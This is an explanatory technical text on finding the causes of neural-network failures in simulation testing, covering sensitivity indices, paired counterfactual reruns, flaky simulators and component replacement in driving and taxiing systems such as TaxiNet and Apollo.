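With independent draws, head turn and lamp each receive their first-order index plus half of the interaction. With the copying script, lamp and brightness receive equal shares although only the lamp affects the network, so a fair division of the variance does not show which parameters have a causal effect. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* acknowledges this limitation and adds that Shapley effects cannot separate interaction from dependence.

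To divide the credit causally, we need to know which parameters determine which others. Gao and Zhao represent these dependencies in a causal graph and credit each variable only with the variation that originates in it. Brightness in the copying script has no variation of its own, so it would get no credit. Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to neural networks in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*. They compare it to a relay race in which each runner is responsible only for the delay they add. Their method assumes that the causal graph is known and that there are no hidden confounders.

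In a simulator, it is often easier to delete the copying line, as in the earlier example. The tester can still use the realistic, dependent distribution to estimate the failure probability.

### The number of runs and the use of surrogates

A standard way to estimate both Sobol indices for *d* parameters takes N(*d* + 2) runs, where N is a base sample size. *Sensitivity-driven Adaptive Contention Window Optimization for IEEE 802.11 based V2I Networks* (2026) uses N = 8,192 to analyse a formula for wireless links between vehicles and roadside equipment. Evaluating the formula takes almost no time, but rendering images in a simulator takes much longer. The simpler face simulator used for SEDE has 13 parameters and takes 20 seconds per image, so the same N would require 122,880 images and about 28 days. Ten Morris paths would require 140 images and about 47 minutes.

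Shapley effects can take far more computation, since 13 parameters can be ordered in over six billion ways. In practice, testers sample some of the orders. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* combines this sampling with estimates from a single set of failing runs, so the method needs no further simulations.

The number of parameters also limits which analyses are practical. In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) used up to 65,536 samples for a small network with eight medical inputs. They judged Sobol analysis practically impossible for large image networks when every pixel is an input. Analysing a few scene parameters instead, such as lamp angle and head turn, keeps the work manageable however many pixels the image has.

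Surrogates reduce the cost further. Joshi, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *GAS*, built them for complete vehicle systems, including a farm vehicle that drives between two rows of crops. A neural network estimates the vehicle's heading and its distance from the centre line from camera images. The method has three steps:

1. Choose 121 true positions and headings, and render 350 images at each one with random crops, growth stages and lighting. Record the average and spread of the network's estimates, and fit a polynomial that predicts them at any other position.
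2. Replace the network with random draws from this fitted distribution, and run the vehicle model at 624 chosen points. Fit a second polynomial to the results.
3. Compute the Sobol indices from the second polynomial.

Sampling-based estimates of the indices needed about a million samples to converge. At the speed of the original simulation, a million time steps would take about eight days. Collecting the images for the first step took 8.5 hours, and computing the indices then took seconds. The second polynomial saved little time, cutting the calculation for the farm vehicle from 9.5 to 6.2 seconds.

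The indices from the polynomial closely matched those from the model in step 2, but Joshi and colleagues could not compare them with the original system because its inputs are different. The indices measure how the current position, heading and perception noise affect the vehicle's next position and heading. They don't measure what makes the vehicle hit the crops, which a tester might want to know. Lighting and crop type are part of the noise, so the indices cannot show which of the two matters.

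Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of polynomial directly to image conditions in *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos*. They tested a network that checks brand emblems in BMW's factories, fitting the polynomial to its output on 100 real photographs taken at different light levels and rotations. Rotation alone accounted for 0.37 of the variance, brightness alone for 0.23 and their interaction for 0.40. For a second network, which classifies photographs of welds, they made 1,000 altered versions of one image. Tilt had the largest first-order index (0.37) and a total index of 0.69.

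These indices describe the network's confidence rather than its failures, and its confidence can change without changing its answer. The emblem test also covered every rotation from −180 to 180 degrees. If emblems on the production line are usually close to upright, rotation could account for a much smaller share of the variation in confidence there.

Polynomials suit smoothly changing outputs such as these but fit a pass-or-fail result badly, because it jumps at the boundary. A tester interested in failures can instead fit the surrogate to the robustness score and count a predicted score below zero as a failure, though the surrogate's errors near the boundary will then affect the sensitivity indices.

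### Reading an index as a causal effect

When the tester sets the parameters independently, a Sobol index measures the size of a causal effect in the simulator, averaged over the chosen ranges. For a parameter that matters only through one threshold, the variance behind the first-order index is

(average effect)² × (share of runs above the threshold) × (share below it)

For head turn, this is 0.5² × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04, and for the lamp it is 0.2² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.01. Each value is the parameter's average effect from the earlier comparison of failure rates, squared and multiplied by the parameter's variance.

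Squaring removes the direction of the effect, so a network that failed when head turn was *below* 0.2 and lamp angle *below* 0.5 would have the same indices as the driver monitor. The indices also don't show the threshold, so a network that failed at head turns between 0.3 and 0.5 and lamp angles above 0.5 would match too. To tell these networks apart, the tester has to plot the failure rate against each parameter or learn a rule.

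The indices also do not identify the mechanism. The lamp's index would be the same whether or not the network was at fault. In *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025) altered the input image and computed Sobol indices for individual units inside the network. A high index shows that a unit responds to an alteration, but not that the network's answer depends on that unit, so they also disabled selected units and examined how the predictions changed.

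Even a correct ranking may not point to a practical remedy. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the safety analysis behind BMW's system for driving in motorway traffic jams. In a simplified example, an obstacle enters the car's lane, and the risk of injury depends mostly on the car's own speed. Lowering the system's maximum speed would have reduced the risk but made the system unavailable too often. Fleet data then showed that the obstacles came from congested traffic in the next lane, so the engineers limited how much faster the car could drive than that traffic, a quantity the sensitivity analysis had not ranked.

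## Changing the scene and running it again

Sensitivity analysis ranks parameters by their average effects over many runs. To learn what caused one failure, a tester can change one thing in the failing run's scene and run it again with every other setting the same, including the random seeds. This is a counterfactual rerun, and any difference in the outcome is an effect of the change.

Reruns like these showed that one of the driver monitor's failures, described earlier, occurred only when the head was turned far and the lamp was high, regardless of brightness. Doctors cannot rerun a case this way, because they cannot see how a patient who had a heart transplant would have fared without it.

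In a closed loop, an early change alters the car's path and therefore every later image, so the tester has to decide what to keep the same. This can include the starting state, the random draws and the rules that govern other road users, but not later events. The other road users may either react to the car or repeat their recorded movements, and this choice can change the test result. If the test car now brakes earlier, a following car that repeats its recorded movements may hit it from behind, although a driver who reacted would have stopped.

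### Pairing runs on the same seeds

To measure an effect on the failure rate, the tester repeats the comparison over many randomly drawn scenes, running each one with and without the change. Let Y₁ be 1 if a scene fails with the change and 0 if it passes, and let Y₀ be the same without the change. The variance of the difference is

Var(Y₁ − Y₀) = Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)

Scenes that are hard without the change tend to be hard with it, so the covariance is usually positive and pairing makes the estimate more precise. For example, fog might raise a network's failure rate from 30 to 33 per cent, with every scene that fails in clear air also failing in fog. A thousand pairs then give a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. Two separate samples of 1,000 scenes give about 2.1 points, too large to detect the effect reliably. Matching the precision of the pairs would take nearly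 15,000 scenes per sample.

Pairs also reveal effects that partly cancel out. Fog might instead turn 15 per cent of scenes from passes into failures and 12 per cent from failures into passes. The failure rate would again rise by three points, but fog would change the outcome of 27 per cent of scenes.

Reusing a seed doesn't guarantee that changing one part of a scene leaves the other random draws the same. Many programs take all their random numbers from one sequence. If adding a pedestrian requires five of them, every later draw shifts by five places, so the traffic changes too. Giving each part of the scene its own sequence avoids this.

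### Flaky simulators

Pairing works fully only if the same settings and seeds always produce the same run, and in many driving simulators they don't. Testers call a test flaky if its result changes between identical runs.

*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) ran each test ten times in five set-ups. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin) also ran each test ten times. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated scenarios for Apollo, an open-source driving system, and looked for collisions that appeared or disappeared between runs.

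| Study | Simulator or driving system | Tests | Flaky tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, conventional controller | 1,000 | 4–16% |
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, Pylot (several neural networks) | 1,000 | 0–6% |
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, Transfuser (one neural network) | 100 | 0–40% |
| Amini and colleagues | BeamNG, built-in driver | 1,000 | 22–74% |
| Amini and colleagues | BeamNG, lane keeping on an empty road | 1,000 | 1% |
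| Osikowicz and colleagues | CARLA, TransFuser++ | 220 | 44% |
| Osikowicz and colleagues | MetaDrive, small neural network | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Huai and colleagues | Apollo | 6,158 | 3% |

The ranges cover different requirements, such as staying in lane or keeping a distance from other cars. The rates are not directly comparable, because Osikowicz and colleagues count a test as flaky whenever the number of violations changes, even if the car fails every time.

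Seeds control only the randomness that programmers put in on purpose. Osikowicz and colleagues list other likely sources of variation between runs, including parallel tasks that finish in a different order, rounding errors, and code that depends on the computer's clock. In 217 of their 220 CARLA scenarios, repeated runs already differed within the first three sets of sensor readings. Small differences can grow. In one scenario, a neighbouring car cuts into the test car's lane. During one run, the neighbouring car pulled ahead first and caused a severe collision that ended the test. In another, it cut in while still behind, and the collision was mild enough for the test car to continue.

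A single rerun is therefore weak evidence. In one of the Apollo scenarios, the car sometimes turned left from a straight-ahead lane and hit a waiting vehicle, but it avoided the collision in 16 of 20 runs. A tester who removed a parked car from this scene and saw one run pass would have learned almost nothing, since the unchanged scene passes 80 per cent of the time. The tester would need 14 passes in a row before the probability of such a streak in the unchanged scene fell below 5 per cent. The tester should also measure the unchanged scene's failure rate on new runs, leaving out the failure that first drew attention to it. As a rule of thumb, Osikowicz and colleagues suggest checking a simulator with at least 30 scenarios and ten runs of each.

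Some testers discard flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1 to 5 per cent of its tests were flaky and leaves them out of its dataset. Discarding them can remove the most informative scenes, because tiny differences are most likely to change the outcome at the edge of a failure region. Amini and colleagues watched recordings of 40 flaky tests and found something physically impossible in only one, in which a road disappeared.

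Repeated runs can also be part of the method. Delta debugging removes parts of a long failing test, keeps each shorter version that still fails, and stops when it can remove no single part without losing the failure. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, adapted it to a lift controller and to two robots controlled by neural networks, a wheeled robot and a robot arm. Their faster version tries each cut with a single run, then checks the result with 30 runs and undoes cuts if the original failure no longer occurs as it did before. The shortened tests often failed more reliably than the originals, probably because the removed parts had added chance variation that sometimes prevented the failure.

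Huai and colleagues avoid the problem for one part of the driving system. Apollo's planner, which chooses the car's path, always gives the same output for the same input. They reconstructed its inputs from messages recorded during the simulation and reproduced the faulty decisions behind 658 collisions. A tester could change one of those inputs, such as the position of the waiting vehicle, and see exactly how the plan changes. This open-loop test would not show what would happen once the car followed the new plan.

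### Changing several settings together

A factorial design runs every combination of a few chosen values. With a low and a high value for each of the driver monitor's three parameters, this takes 2³ = 8 runs. Two runs fail, both with a large head turn and a high lamp. The background is bright in one and dark in the other. The eight runs reveal the interaction between head turn and lamp, which changing one parameter at a time can miss.

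Every extra parameter doubles the number of runs, so testers often run only a fraction of the combinations, which can make an irrelevant parameter look like a cause. Here is half of the design for the driver monitor:

| Head turn | Lamp angle | Brightness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | High | Pass |
| High | Low | Low | Pass |
| Low | High | Low | Pass |
| High | High | High | Fail |

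Although every pair of parameters takes all four combinations of low and high, the design cannot separate an effect of brightness from the interaction of head turn and lamp angle, because brightness is high exactly when the other two are both low or both high. One of the two bright runs fails and neither dark run does, so brightness appears to have an effect. In the remaining four runs the failure has a dark background, so the apparent effect cancels out across all eight.

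Tests on images can use larger designs. Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, rendered about 7 million images, varying pose, position, size, background and lighting colour one at a time, in pairs and all together. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, used a much smaller grid and found an interaction between size and background. Their network usually recognised an orange at double size, but failed when an orange that size was in front of one well-lit mountain scene.

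### The mug experiment

3DB is a tool that renders an object under conditions the user chooses. Leclerc and colleagues used it to test ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and followed one weakness from a first observation to a controlled experiment:

1. They rendered a coffee mug from many angles and recorded how accurate the network was when each part of the mug was visible. Accuracy was lower when the interior was visible.
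2. They looked through the training photographs and noticed that mugs usually had coffee in them. They suspected that the network relied partly on the contents.
3. They wrote a control that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee.
4. They chose viewpoints from which the interior was visible, and rendered a range of mixtures at each one.
5. They compared the network's answers at each fixed viewpoint. The answer stayed the same for all the liquids at only 20.7 per cent of viewpoints.

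The first step could not identify a cause, because a camera that looks into a mug also looks down on it, and the unusual angle might have lowered the accuracy. The last step kept the viewpoint fixed, so the angle cannot explain the changes seen there, and in this simulator the contents do affect the answer. The network was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, and adding water or milk shifted its answers towards labels such as "bucket", "cup" and "pill bottle".

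The experiment does not show that the contents explain the original drop in accuracy. To test that, the team would have had to compare views with the interior visible and hidden, with and without coffee, and see whether coffee removed the difference in accuracy. The 20.7 per cent figure also depends on how many mixtures they tried, since each extra mixture is another chance for the network's answer to change. Even on a plain white background and in an easy pose, the network got only 13.4 per cent of renderings of this mug right, so many of the changes may have been from one wrong answer to another. The team later photographed real versions of some rendered scenes, but those scenes varied the objects' placement, not the liquid.

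### Comparing two kinds of network

The same approach can compare networks. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues, 2022) tested five pairs of networks on 272,000 rendered images of 92 objects in a kitchen under 27 kinds of lighting. Each pair consisted of a ConvNext and a Swin, closely matched in size and in accuracy on real photographs. ConvNext is a convolutional network, which builds up its answer from small neighbouring patches of an image, and Swin is a transformer, which learns how strongly to relate patches to one another.

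Raw accuracy on partly hidden objects would also depend on how well a network copes with rendered images in general. Ruiz and colleagues therefore begin with easy reference scenes, such as an object in full view. They keep only the scenes the network gets right, change one factor and count how many it still gets right. If a network recognises 80 of 100 reference objects and 60 of those 80 after the objects shrink, it scores 75 per cent.

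ConvNext kept more of its correct answers than Swin on average when the object or the camera turned, and most of its larger versions also did better with small objects. Swin was slightly better when something blocked the view, especially when it blocked most of the object. All the networks lost many correct answers, but larger networks and those trained on more data lost fewer.

The score has a weakness of its own. Each network starts from a different set of scenes, so one that recognises only the easiest objects also gets the easiest test. This matters little for the largest networks in the size test, which recognised 90.5 and 93.8 per cent of the reference objects. (An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses.)

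Both these studies tested networks that are now old, but slightly newer ones had similar weaknesses. Ibrahim and colleagues tested 11 models, including CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images. They trained the models further on objects in standard conditions. Accuracy then fell by an average of 50 percentage points when the pose changed, 22 when the background changed, 20 when the size changed and only 3 when the lighting colour changed. More training data helped, but the choice of architecture made little difference.

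Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *BEHAVIOR Vision Suite*, tested leading detectors that can look for any object a user names. They made short videos in which only one factor changed. Detection got sharply worse once less than half of an object was visible, and it also got worse when doors, drawers or laptops were open. Image models have improved a great deal since 2024, so these results are no substitute for testing a current model. Sorokin and Friedl's 2026 search still found many car interiors that vision-language models described wrongly, but it did not isolate one factor at a time.

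### Necessity and sufficiency

A factor can matter because failures don't happen without it, or because adding it is enough to produce one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined a probability for each. Let X be 1 if the factor is present in a run and 0 if it is absent, and let Y be 1 if the run fails:

Probability of necessity: PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

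Among runs that had the factor and failed, PN is the share that would have passed without it. Among runs that lacked the factor and passed, PS is the share that would have failed with it.

The driver monitor fails only when the head turn is above 0.8, so lowering the head turn below that threshold always prevents the failure, and its necessity is 1. Raising a smaller head turn above 0.8 causes a failure only if the lamp is above 0.5, which is true of half the runs, so the sufficiency is 0.5. Crossing the lamp threshold also has a necessity of 1, but its sufficiency is 0.2, because only a fifth of runs have a head turn above 0.8. An engineer could therefore prevent every failure by keeping either parameter below its threshold, although a high lamp value alone is a poor predictor of failure.

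Failure rates alone often cannot determine these probabilities. In the earlier example, the network fails whenever the lamp is on the side to which the head turns. Its failure rate is 50 per cent for either lamp position, and these rates are compatible with any necessity from 0 to 1. Paired reruns show that the necessity is 1, because moving the lamp to the other side prevents every failure.

In a flaky simulator, the tester cannot hold all the randomness fixed and so can only put bounds on a cause's necessity, which is the probability that a failure with the cause present would not have happened without it. If a scene fails in 80 per cent of runs with a parked van and 20 per cent without it, the van's necessity is at least (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75.

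### When either cause is enough

The simplest way to test whether something caused a failure is to remove it and see whether the failure still happens. This test can give the wrong answer when two causes are present and each is enough to produce the failure. For example, the earlier network fails when the head turn is above 0.8 *or* the lamp angle is above 0.5. In a run with a head turn of 0.9 and a lamp angle of 0.7, lowering either one alone doesn't prevent the failure. The test therefore identifies neither as a cause, although nothing else in the scene is responsible.

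Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's 2005 definition of actual causation solves this by letting the tester change other factors before applying the but-for test. If the tester lowers the lamp to 0.3, the network still fails because of the head turn. If the tester then lowers the head turn too, the network passes, so the head turn counts as a cause. By the same reasoning, so does the lamp. The failure has to persist after the first change to show that the suspected cause can sustain it. Brightness is not a cause, because changing it makes no difference at any setting of the lamp and head turn.

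Halpern later proposed a stricter version, in which the tester may hold other factors fixed only at their actual values. Under this version, neither parameter alone is a cause, but the pair is, because the failure disappears only when the tester changes both. Under either version, the engineer learns that there are two problems to fix.

Holding factors at their actual values also helps when one event prevents another. For example, a car might hit a parked van and stop, when it would otherwise have hit a cyclist further on. Without the van there is still a collision, so the van is not a cause under the but-for test. If the tester removes the van but keeps the car from hitting the cyclist, as in the original run, there is no collision, so the van was the cause. In practice, the tester can get the same answer by defining the failure as a collision with the van.

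When either of two causes is enough to produce a failure, delta debugging reports only one of them. On the obstacle track of Yaacov and colleagues, either of two sets of obstacles is enough for a crash, and delta debugging could stop at either set, depending on which obstacle it removed first.

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, apply the theory of actual causation to the pixels of a single image. Their tool looks for a small set of pixels that is enough for the network to give the same answer when all the others are masked. On average, 3 to 5 per cent of the image was enough. For a failure of the driver monitor, the set might be a reflection on the driver's cheek. But no camera would record an image with 95 per cent of its pixels masked, whereas moving the lamp in a simulator changes the reflections and shadows together, as it would in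 a car.

Something that causes failures in general may not have caused a particular failure. Rain may raise a car's crash rate, for example, but a crash that happened in the rain may happen again in a dry rerun. Testing every failure in a sample connects claims about particular failures to claims about failures in general, because the share that a dry rerun prevents is an estimate of rain's probability of necessity. As with sensitivity indices computed from failing runs, this works only if the failures are drawn from the failure distribution, not found by a guided search.

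### One parameter that changes several things

Lowering the sun in a simulator dims the scene, lengthens the shadows and can cause glare in the lens. A randomised experiment can prove that a low sun causes failures without showing which of these changes is responsible. Engineers need to know which one it is, because a lens hood might reduce glare but wouldn't change the shadows.

Some renderers let the tester switch off shadows or glare and adjust the exposure separately. The results might look like this invented example:

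| Scene | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| High sun | 5% |
| Low sun | 35% |
| Low sun, shadows off | 33% |
| Low sun, brightness matched to high sun | 34% |
| Low sun, glare off | 8% |
| High sun, glare added | 12% |

Removing the glare prevents most of the extra failures under a low sun, but adding glare to scenes with a high sun causes few. Glare must therefore cause most of these failures in combination with another effect of the low sun. Long shadows and dim light might each be enough to make glare harmful, which would explain why removing only one of them changed so little. The next run should remove both and keep the glare.

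A low sun without shadows never occurs in reality, and a network may respond strangely to such an image. Where possible, the tester should use changes that could really happen, such as shading the lens or moving a building in front of the sun.

Ruiz and colleagues had the same problem when they moved the camera in a circle around an object, which changed both the view of the object and the direction of the light. They therefore ran a second test with a fixed camera and a rotating object. ConvNext's lead over Swin was smaller in this test, and they take this as a sign that part of the lead came from ConvNext being more robust to changes in lighting. But moving the camera also changed the background, so lighting may not explain the whole difference.

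In 3DB, changing the background also changes the light that falls on the mug. Across 408 backgrounds, the network recognised the mug more often when the background contained fewer edges, and Leclerc and colleagues suggest that clutter makes the mug harder to recognise. Changing the picture behind the mug while keeping the light fixed would separate the effect of clutter from that of lighting.

### Could the car have avoided the collision?

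To find out whether a collision was avoidable, the tester reruns the same scene and changes what the car does.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 14 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, and the car can decelerate at no more than 7 m/s². Stopping takes 15²/(2 × 7) = 16.1 metres, so braking cannot prevent the collision even with an instant reaction. If the network failed to detect the pedestrian, that error was not a but-for cause of the collision, unless the car could have swerved. The error may still have made the collision much worse. The car would have hit the pedestrian at √(15² − 2 × 7 × 14) = 5.4 m/s with full braking, compared with 15 m/s without braking. A tester who records only whether a collision happened would miss this effect.

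The answer also depends on when the rerun begins. Once the pedestrian appeared, braking could not have prevented the collision, but driving more slowly beforehand could have. At 12 m/s, the car would need only 10.3 metres to stop, leaving about 0.3 seconds to react. Any fault therefore lay in the choice of speed, not in pedestrian detection.

A tester can find the last chance to avoid a collision by saving the simulation's state at short intervals and trying hard braking and several kinds of swerve from each one. If the last successful restart comes before the hazard was visible, faster detection would not have helped. One successful manoeuvre proves that the collision was avoidable, but it may have been avoidable even if every attempt failed, because the tester may not have tried the manoeuvre that would have worked.

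Flaky reruns can also show that a collision was avoidable, with no extra work. Apollo avoided the waiting vehicle in 16 of 20 runs, so the system that caused that collision could clearly have avoided it. If no manoeuvre avoids a collision, the tester should set the run aside before learning failure rules. Otherwise a rule such as "pedestrian closer than 16 metres at 15 m/s" may seem to describe a weakness of the network when it only describes the limits of the car's brakes.

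## Changing the system: replaced components and retraining

When a collision was avoidable, the tester still has to find out which part of the system failed to avoid it. Rain can raise the crash rate in a simulator because a network misses pedestrians or because the controller brakes too late on a wet road. To separate these explanations, the tester keeps the scene the same and changes the system. The tester can replace a component's output with the correct answer, change a software setting or retrain the network.

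Many driving systems are modular. Perception detects objects, prediction estimates where they will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Errors spread from one module to the next, so it is hard to tell where a failure began. Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, give the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's software detected her 5.2 seconds before the impact, but it classified her first as a stationary vehicle and later as an unknown static object. These changes erased her tracking history, so the software predicted her path wrongly, though a more cautious planner might have braked anyway.

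### The TaxiNet study

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched for failures, did a controlled rerun, replaced a component and retrained the neural network. They tested TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers a taxiing aircraft along the centre line of a runway. Its neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and how far its heading is off. A hand-coded controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing did not at first tell the testers which images it had used for training, so they could not aim the search at known gaps in the training data.

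The team used VerifAI, a toolkit for testing systems that contain neural networks, with the flight simulator X-Plane. They ran more than 4,000 random 30-second simulations, varying the aircraft's starting position and heading, the time of day, the clouds and the rain. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centre line. It had to come within 1.5 metres of the line in the first 10 seconds and stay there. TaxiNet met this requirement in only 55.2 per cent of runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1 per cent.

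Plotting the robustness score against each parameter revealed three patterns:

- TaxiNet consistently failed in the early morning. At 8 am it did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky.
- When the aircraft started about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along the runway, it veered off completely.
- On clear afternoons, performance was erratic and often poor. At 2 pm, TaxiNet did better under dark clouds than under a clear sky.

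Fremont and colleagues attributed the early-morning failures to dim light. The airport map showed that another runway crosses at about 1,450 metres, and the simulated images showed that the crossing hides the centre line and edge markings. Both explanations are plausible, but they are based on the plots and images. Brightening an early-morning scene without changing anything else would directly test the dim-light explanation.

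TaxiNet's poor performance on clear afternoons was harder to explain. The scene was well lit, and too much light couldn't be the problem, because TaxiNet did very well at noon, when the light was brightest. The team then noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. The shadow is much fainter under clouds.

To test whether the shadow was responsible, they fixed the aircraft's position, kept the sky clear and varied only the time of day, once with X-Plane's shadows on and once with them off. Without shadows, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. This is much stronger evidence than the difference between clear and cloudy runs in the original sample. It never rained under a clear sky in that sample, so rain could also explain the difference.

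The shadow experiment did not show which component was at fault, so the team repeated the failing runs with the aircraft's true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every run now met the requirement. The controller therefore worked in all these scenes when it had correct estimates, and the failures depended on the network's errors.

This test doesn't show that a different network could have avoided those errors. An early-morning image might be too dark for any network to work out the aircraft's position. The team got some evidence on this by training new versions of the network, using the same training settings and training sets of the same size as the original.

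| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| New set, random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| New set, scenes spread evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set, mostly near the crossing or the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

After training on the new random scenes, the network performed about equally well all day and under every type of cloud, so the early-morning and afternoon images must have contained enough information to steer by. The evidence from the crossing is less clear. The network trained with extra images from that area rarely left the runway there, but the aircraft still typically strayed several metres from the line. Better training might fix this, or the hidden markings might limit how well any network can steer there.

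### Finding the faulty component automatically

TaxiNet has only two main components, so one replacement was enough. Wan and colleagues automated the approach for Apollo, the open-source driving system. The simulator knows where every object is and where it will go, so it can provide correct outputs for perception and prediction, as well as for localisation, the component that estimates the car's own position. To imitate perfect control, it moves the car exactly along the planned path. Nobody has a perfect planner to use as a substitute, so the method checks planning indirectly:

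1. Replace every component except planning with its ideal substitute and rerun the scene. If the violation still happens, blame planning.
2. Otherwise, replace perception, prediction, control and localisation one at a time. Blame the first whose replacement prevents the violation.
3. Within that component, search for the last moment at which switching to correct outputs still prevents the violation. For planning, find the first planned path that breaks a rule.

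In the third step, Wan and colleagues group the messages by the car's position, speed and acceleration when a component produced them. They cannot match messages exactly between runs because no two runs are identical.

They tested the method on eight real bugs, six from Apollo's records of past fixes and two from an earlier study. It identified the right component and a faulty output for all eight, in 17.2 minutes or less. However, seven of the bugs were in planning, so a tool that always picked planning would also have found the right component for those seven. The team's tests with artificial faults are more informative about the other components. In those tests, the method always found the right component and missed the exact faulty output only once, for a control fault.

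The first step wrongly attributes unavoidable collisions to planning, because they happen even with ideal versions of every component except planning. The tester should exclude these collisions before this step.

### When the substitute is too good

Replacing a component with a perfect one can also prevent a failure that a different component caused. Suppose a perception module detects a pedestrian from 40 metres away, as required. The car is travelling at 15 m/s and needs 16.1 metres to brake. A faulty planner takes 2 seconds to react instead of the required 0.5, so the car covers 30 metres before it starts to brake. It needs 46.1 metres in total and hits the pedestrian. A perfect perception module could prevent this collision by detecting the pedestrian from further away, even though the planner caused it.

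If the tester replaces perception with data from the simulator, the planner receives information about the pedestrian at 80 metres and the car stops in time. This result suggests that perception was at fault, although it met its requirement. A substitute that only met the requirement would report the pedestrian correctly from 40 metres, and the collision would still happen. The tester should therefore substitute the component's required output rather than perfect output.

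A similar problem affects part of the evidence for MoDitector, a tool that searches for collisions in which only one module makes an error. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025, *MoDitector*) tested it in CARLA on Pylot, another modular driving system. The tool evaluates each module on the inputs it received. For example, if perception places a car half a metre too far left, the tool shifts the car's true future path by the same half metre before comparing it with the predicted path. It counts a collision only if the chosen module alone made an error in the last half second.

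The search found an average of 216.7 such collisions over three repetitions, while the best existing tool found 79.0. To check the attributions, Wang, Cheng and colleagues reran the collisions, replacing the blamed module's outputs with correct ones.

| Module blamed | Collisions found | Prevented in the rerun | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 55.3 | 89.2% | True object positions |
| Prediction | 75.3 | 89.3% | True future paths |
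| Planning | 71.7 | 100% | Immediate braking |
| Control | 14.3 | 100% | Immediate braking |

The 100 per cent figures for planning and control are weak evidence, because immediate braking prevents many collisions whatever caused them. The perception and prediction figures are more convincing, but they also need to be compared with results for collisions blamed on other modules. If true object positions also prevented most of the collisions blamed on prediction, the 89.2 per cent figure would be little evidence that perception errors caused the collisions blamed on perception. About a tenth of the collisions blamed on perception or prediction still happened when the blamed module's outputs were correct, so its errors were not necessary for them.

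### More than one fault

Wan and colleagues assume that each violation has a single faulty component. If perception and prediction each make an error that is enough to cause a crash on its own, the method identifies no component, because it replaces only one at a time. If the crash needs both errors, the method attributes it to perception, which it checks first.

The team defends the assumption with a calculation. Waymo's cars can go up to 18,000 miles without a human taking over, so the chance of a given bug appearing in a particular mile is less than 1 in 18,000. The chance of two independent bugs causing the same violation would then be around 1 in 324 million. But errors in different modules are often not independent, since a difficult scene can cause errors in several modules at once, and testers deliberately look for difficult scenes.

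Wang, Cheng and colleagues provide evidence that several errors often occur together. They ran two existing search tools on Pylot and found 363 collisions. They could not attribute 237 of these (65 per cent) to a single module, typically because several modules had made errors. Many of those errors may have been harmless, since when the team added moderate noise to the output of one module at a time in runs that normally passed, no more than 17 per cent of the runs failed on average. We don't know how many of the 237 collisions had more than one cause, but we have little reason to think that such collisions are as rare as one in millions.

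Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, developed a method for finding several faults in perception alone. They studied Autoware, an open-source driving system that can combine a camera with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Several detectors work in parallel, and later modules merge their results. The method works as follows:

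1. Record the output of every module and mark those with missing objects, objects that don't exist, wrong classes or wrong positions.
2. Where two branches merge, correct the output of the shorter branch and rerun. If the merged result becomes correct, keep that branch for further study and drop the other. If not, drop the corrected branch.
3. In the remaining chain of modules, correct the first half and rerun. If the failure persists, the second half contains a fault.
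4. Check the first half separately, using its own output to judge success, because a fault in the second half could hide its effect. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on smaller parts until every module is classified.

The team compared this with other methods, including the one by Wan and colleagues. The F1 score in this table combines the share of flagged modules that were faulty with the share of faulty modules that the method found.

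| Faults | Wang, Zhou and colleagues | Method of Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults reported by Autoware developers | 95.4% | 67.2% |
| One artificial fault | 96.7% | 91.2% |
| Two artificial faults | 88.6% | 57.3% |

The gap is small for single faults. When there are two faults, Wan and colleagues' method stops after finding one, so it can find at most half of them.

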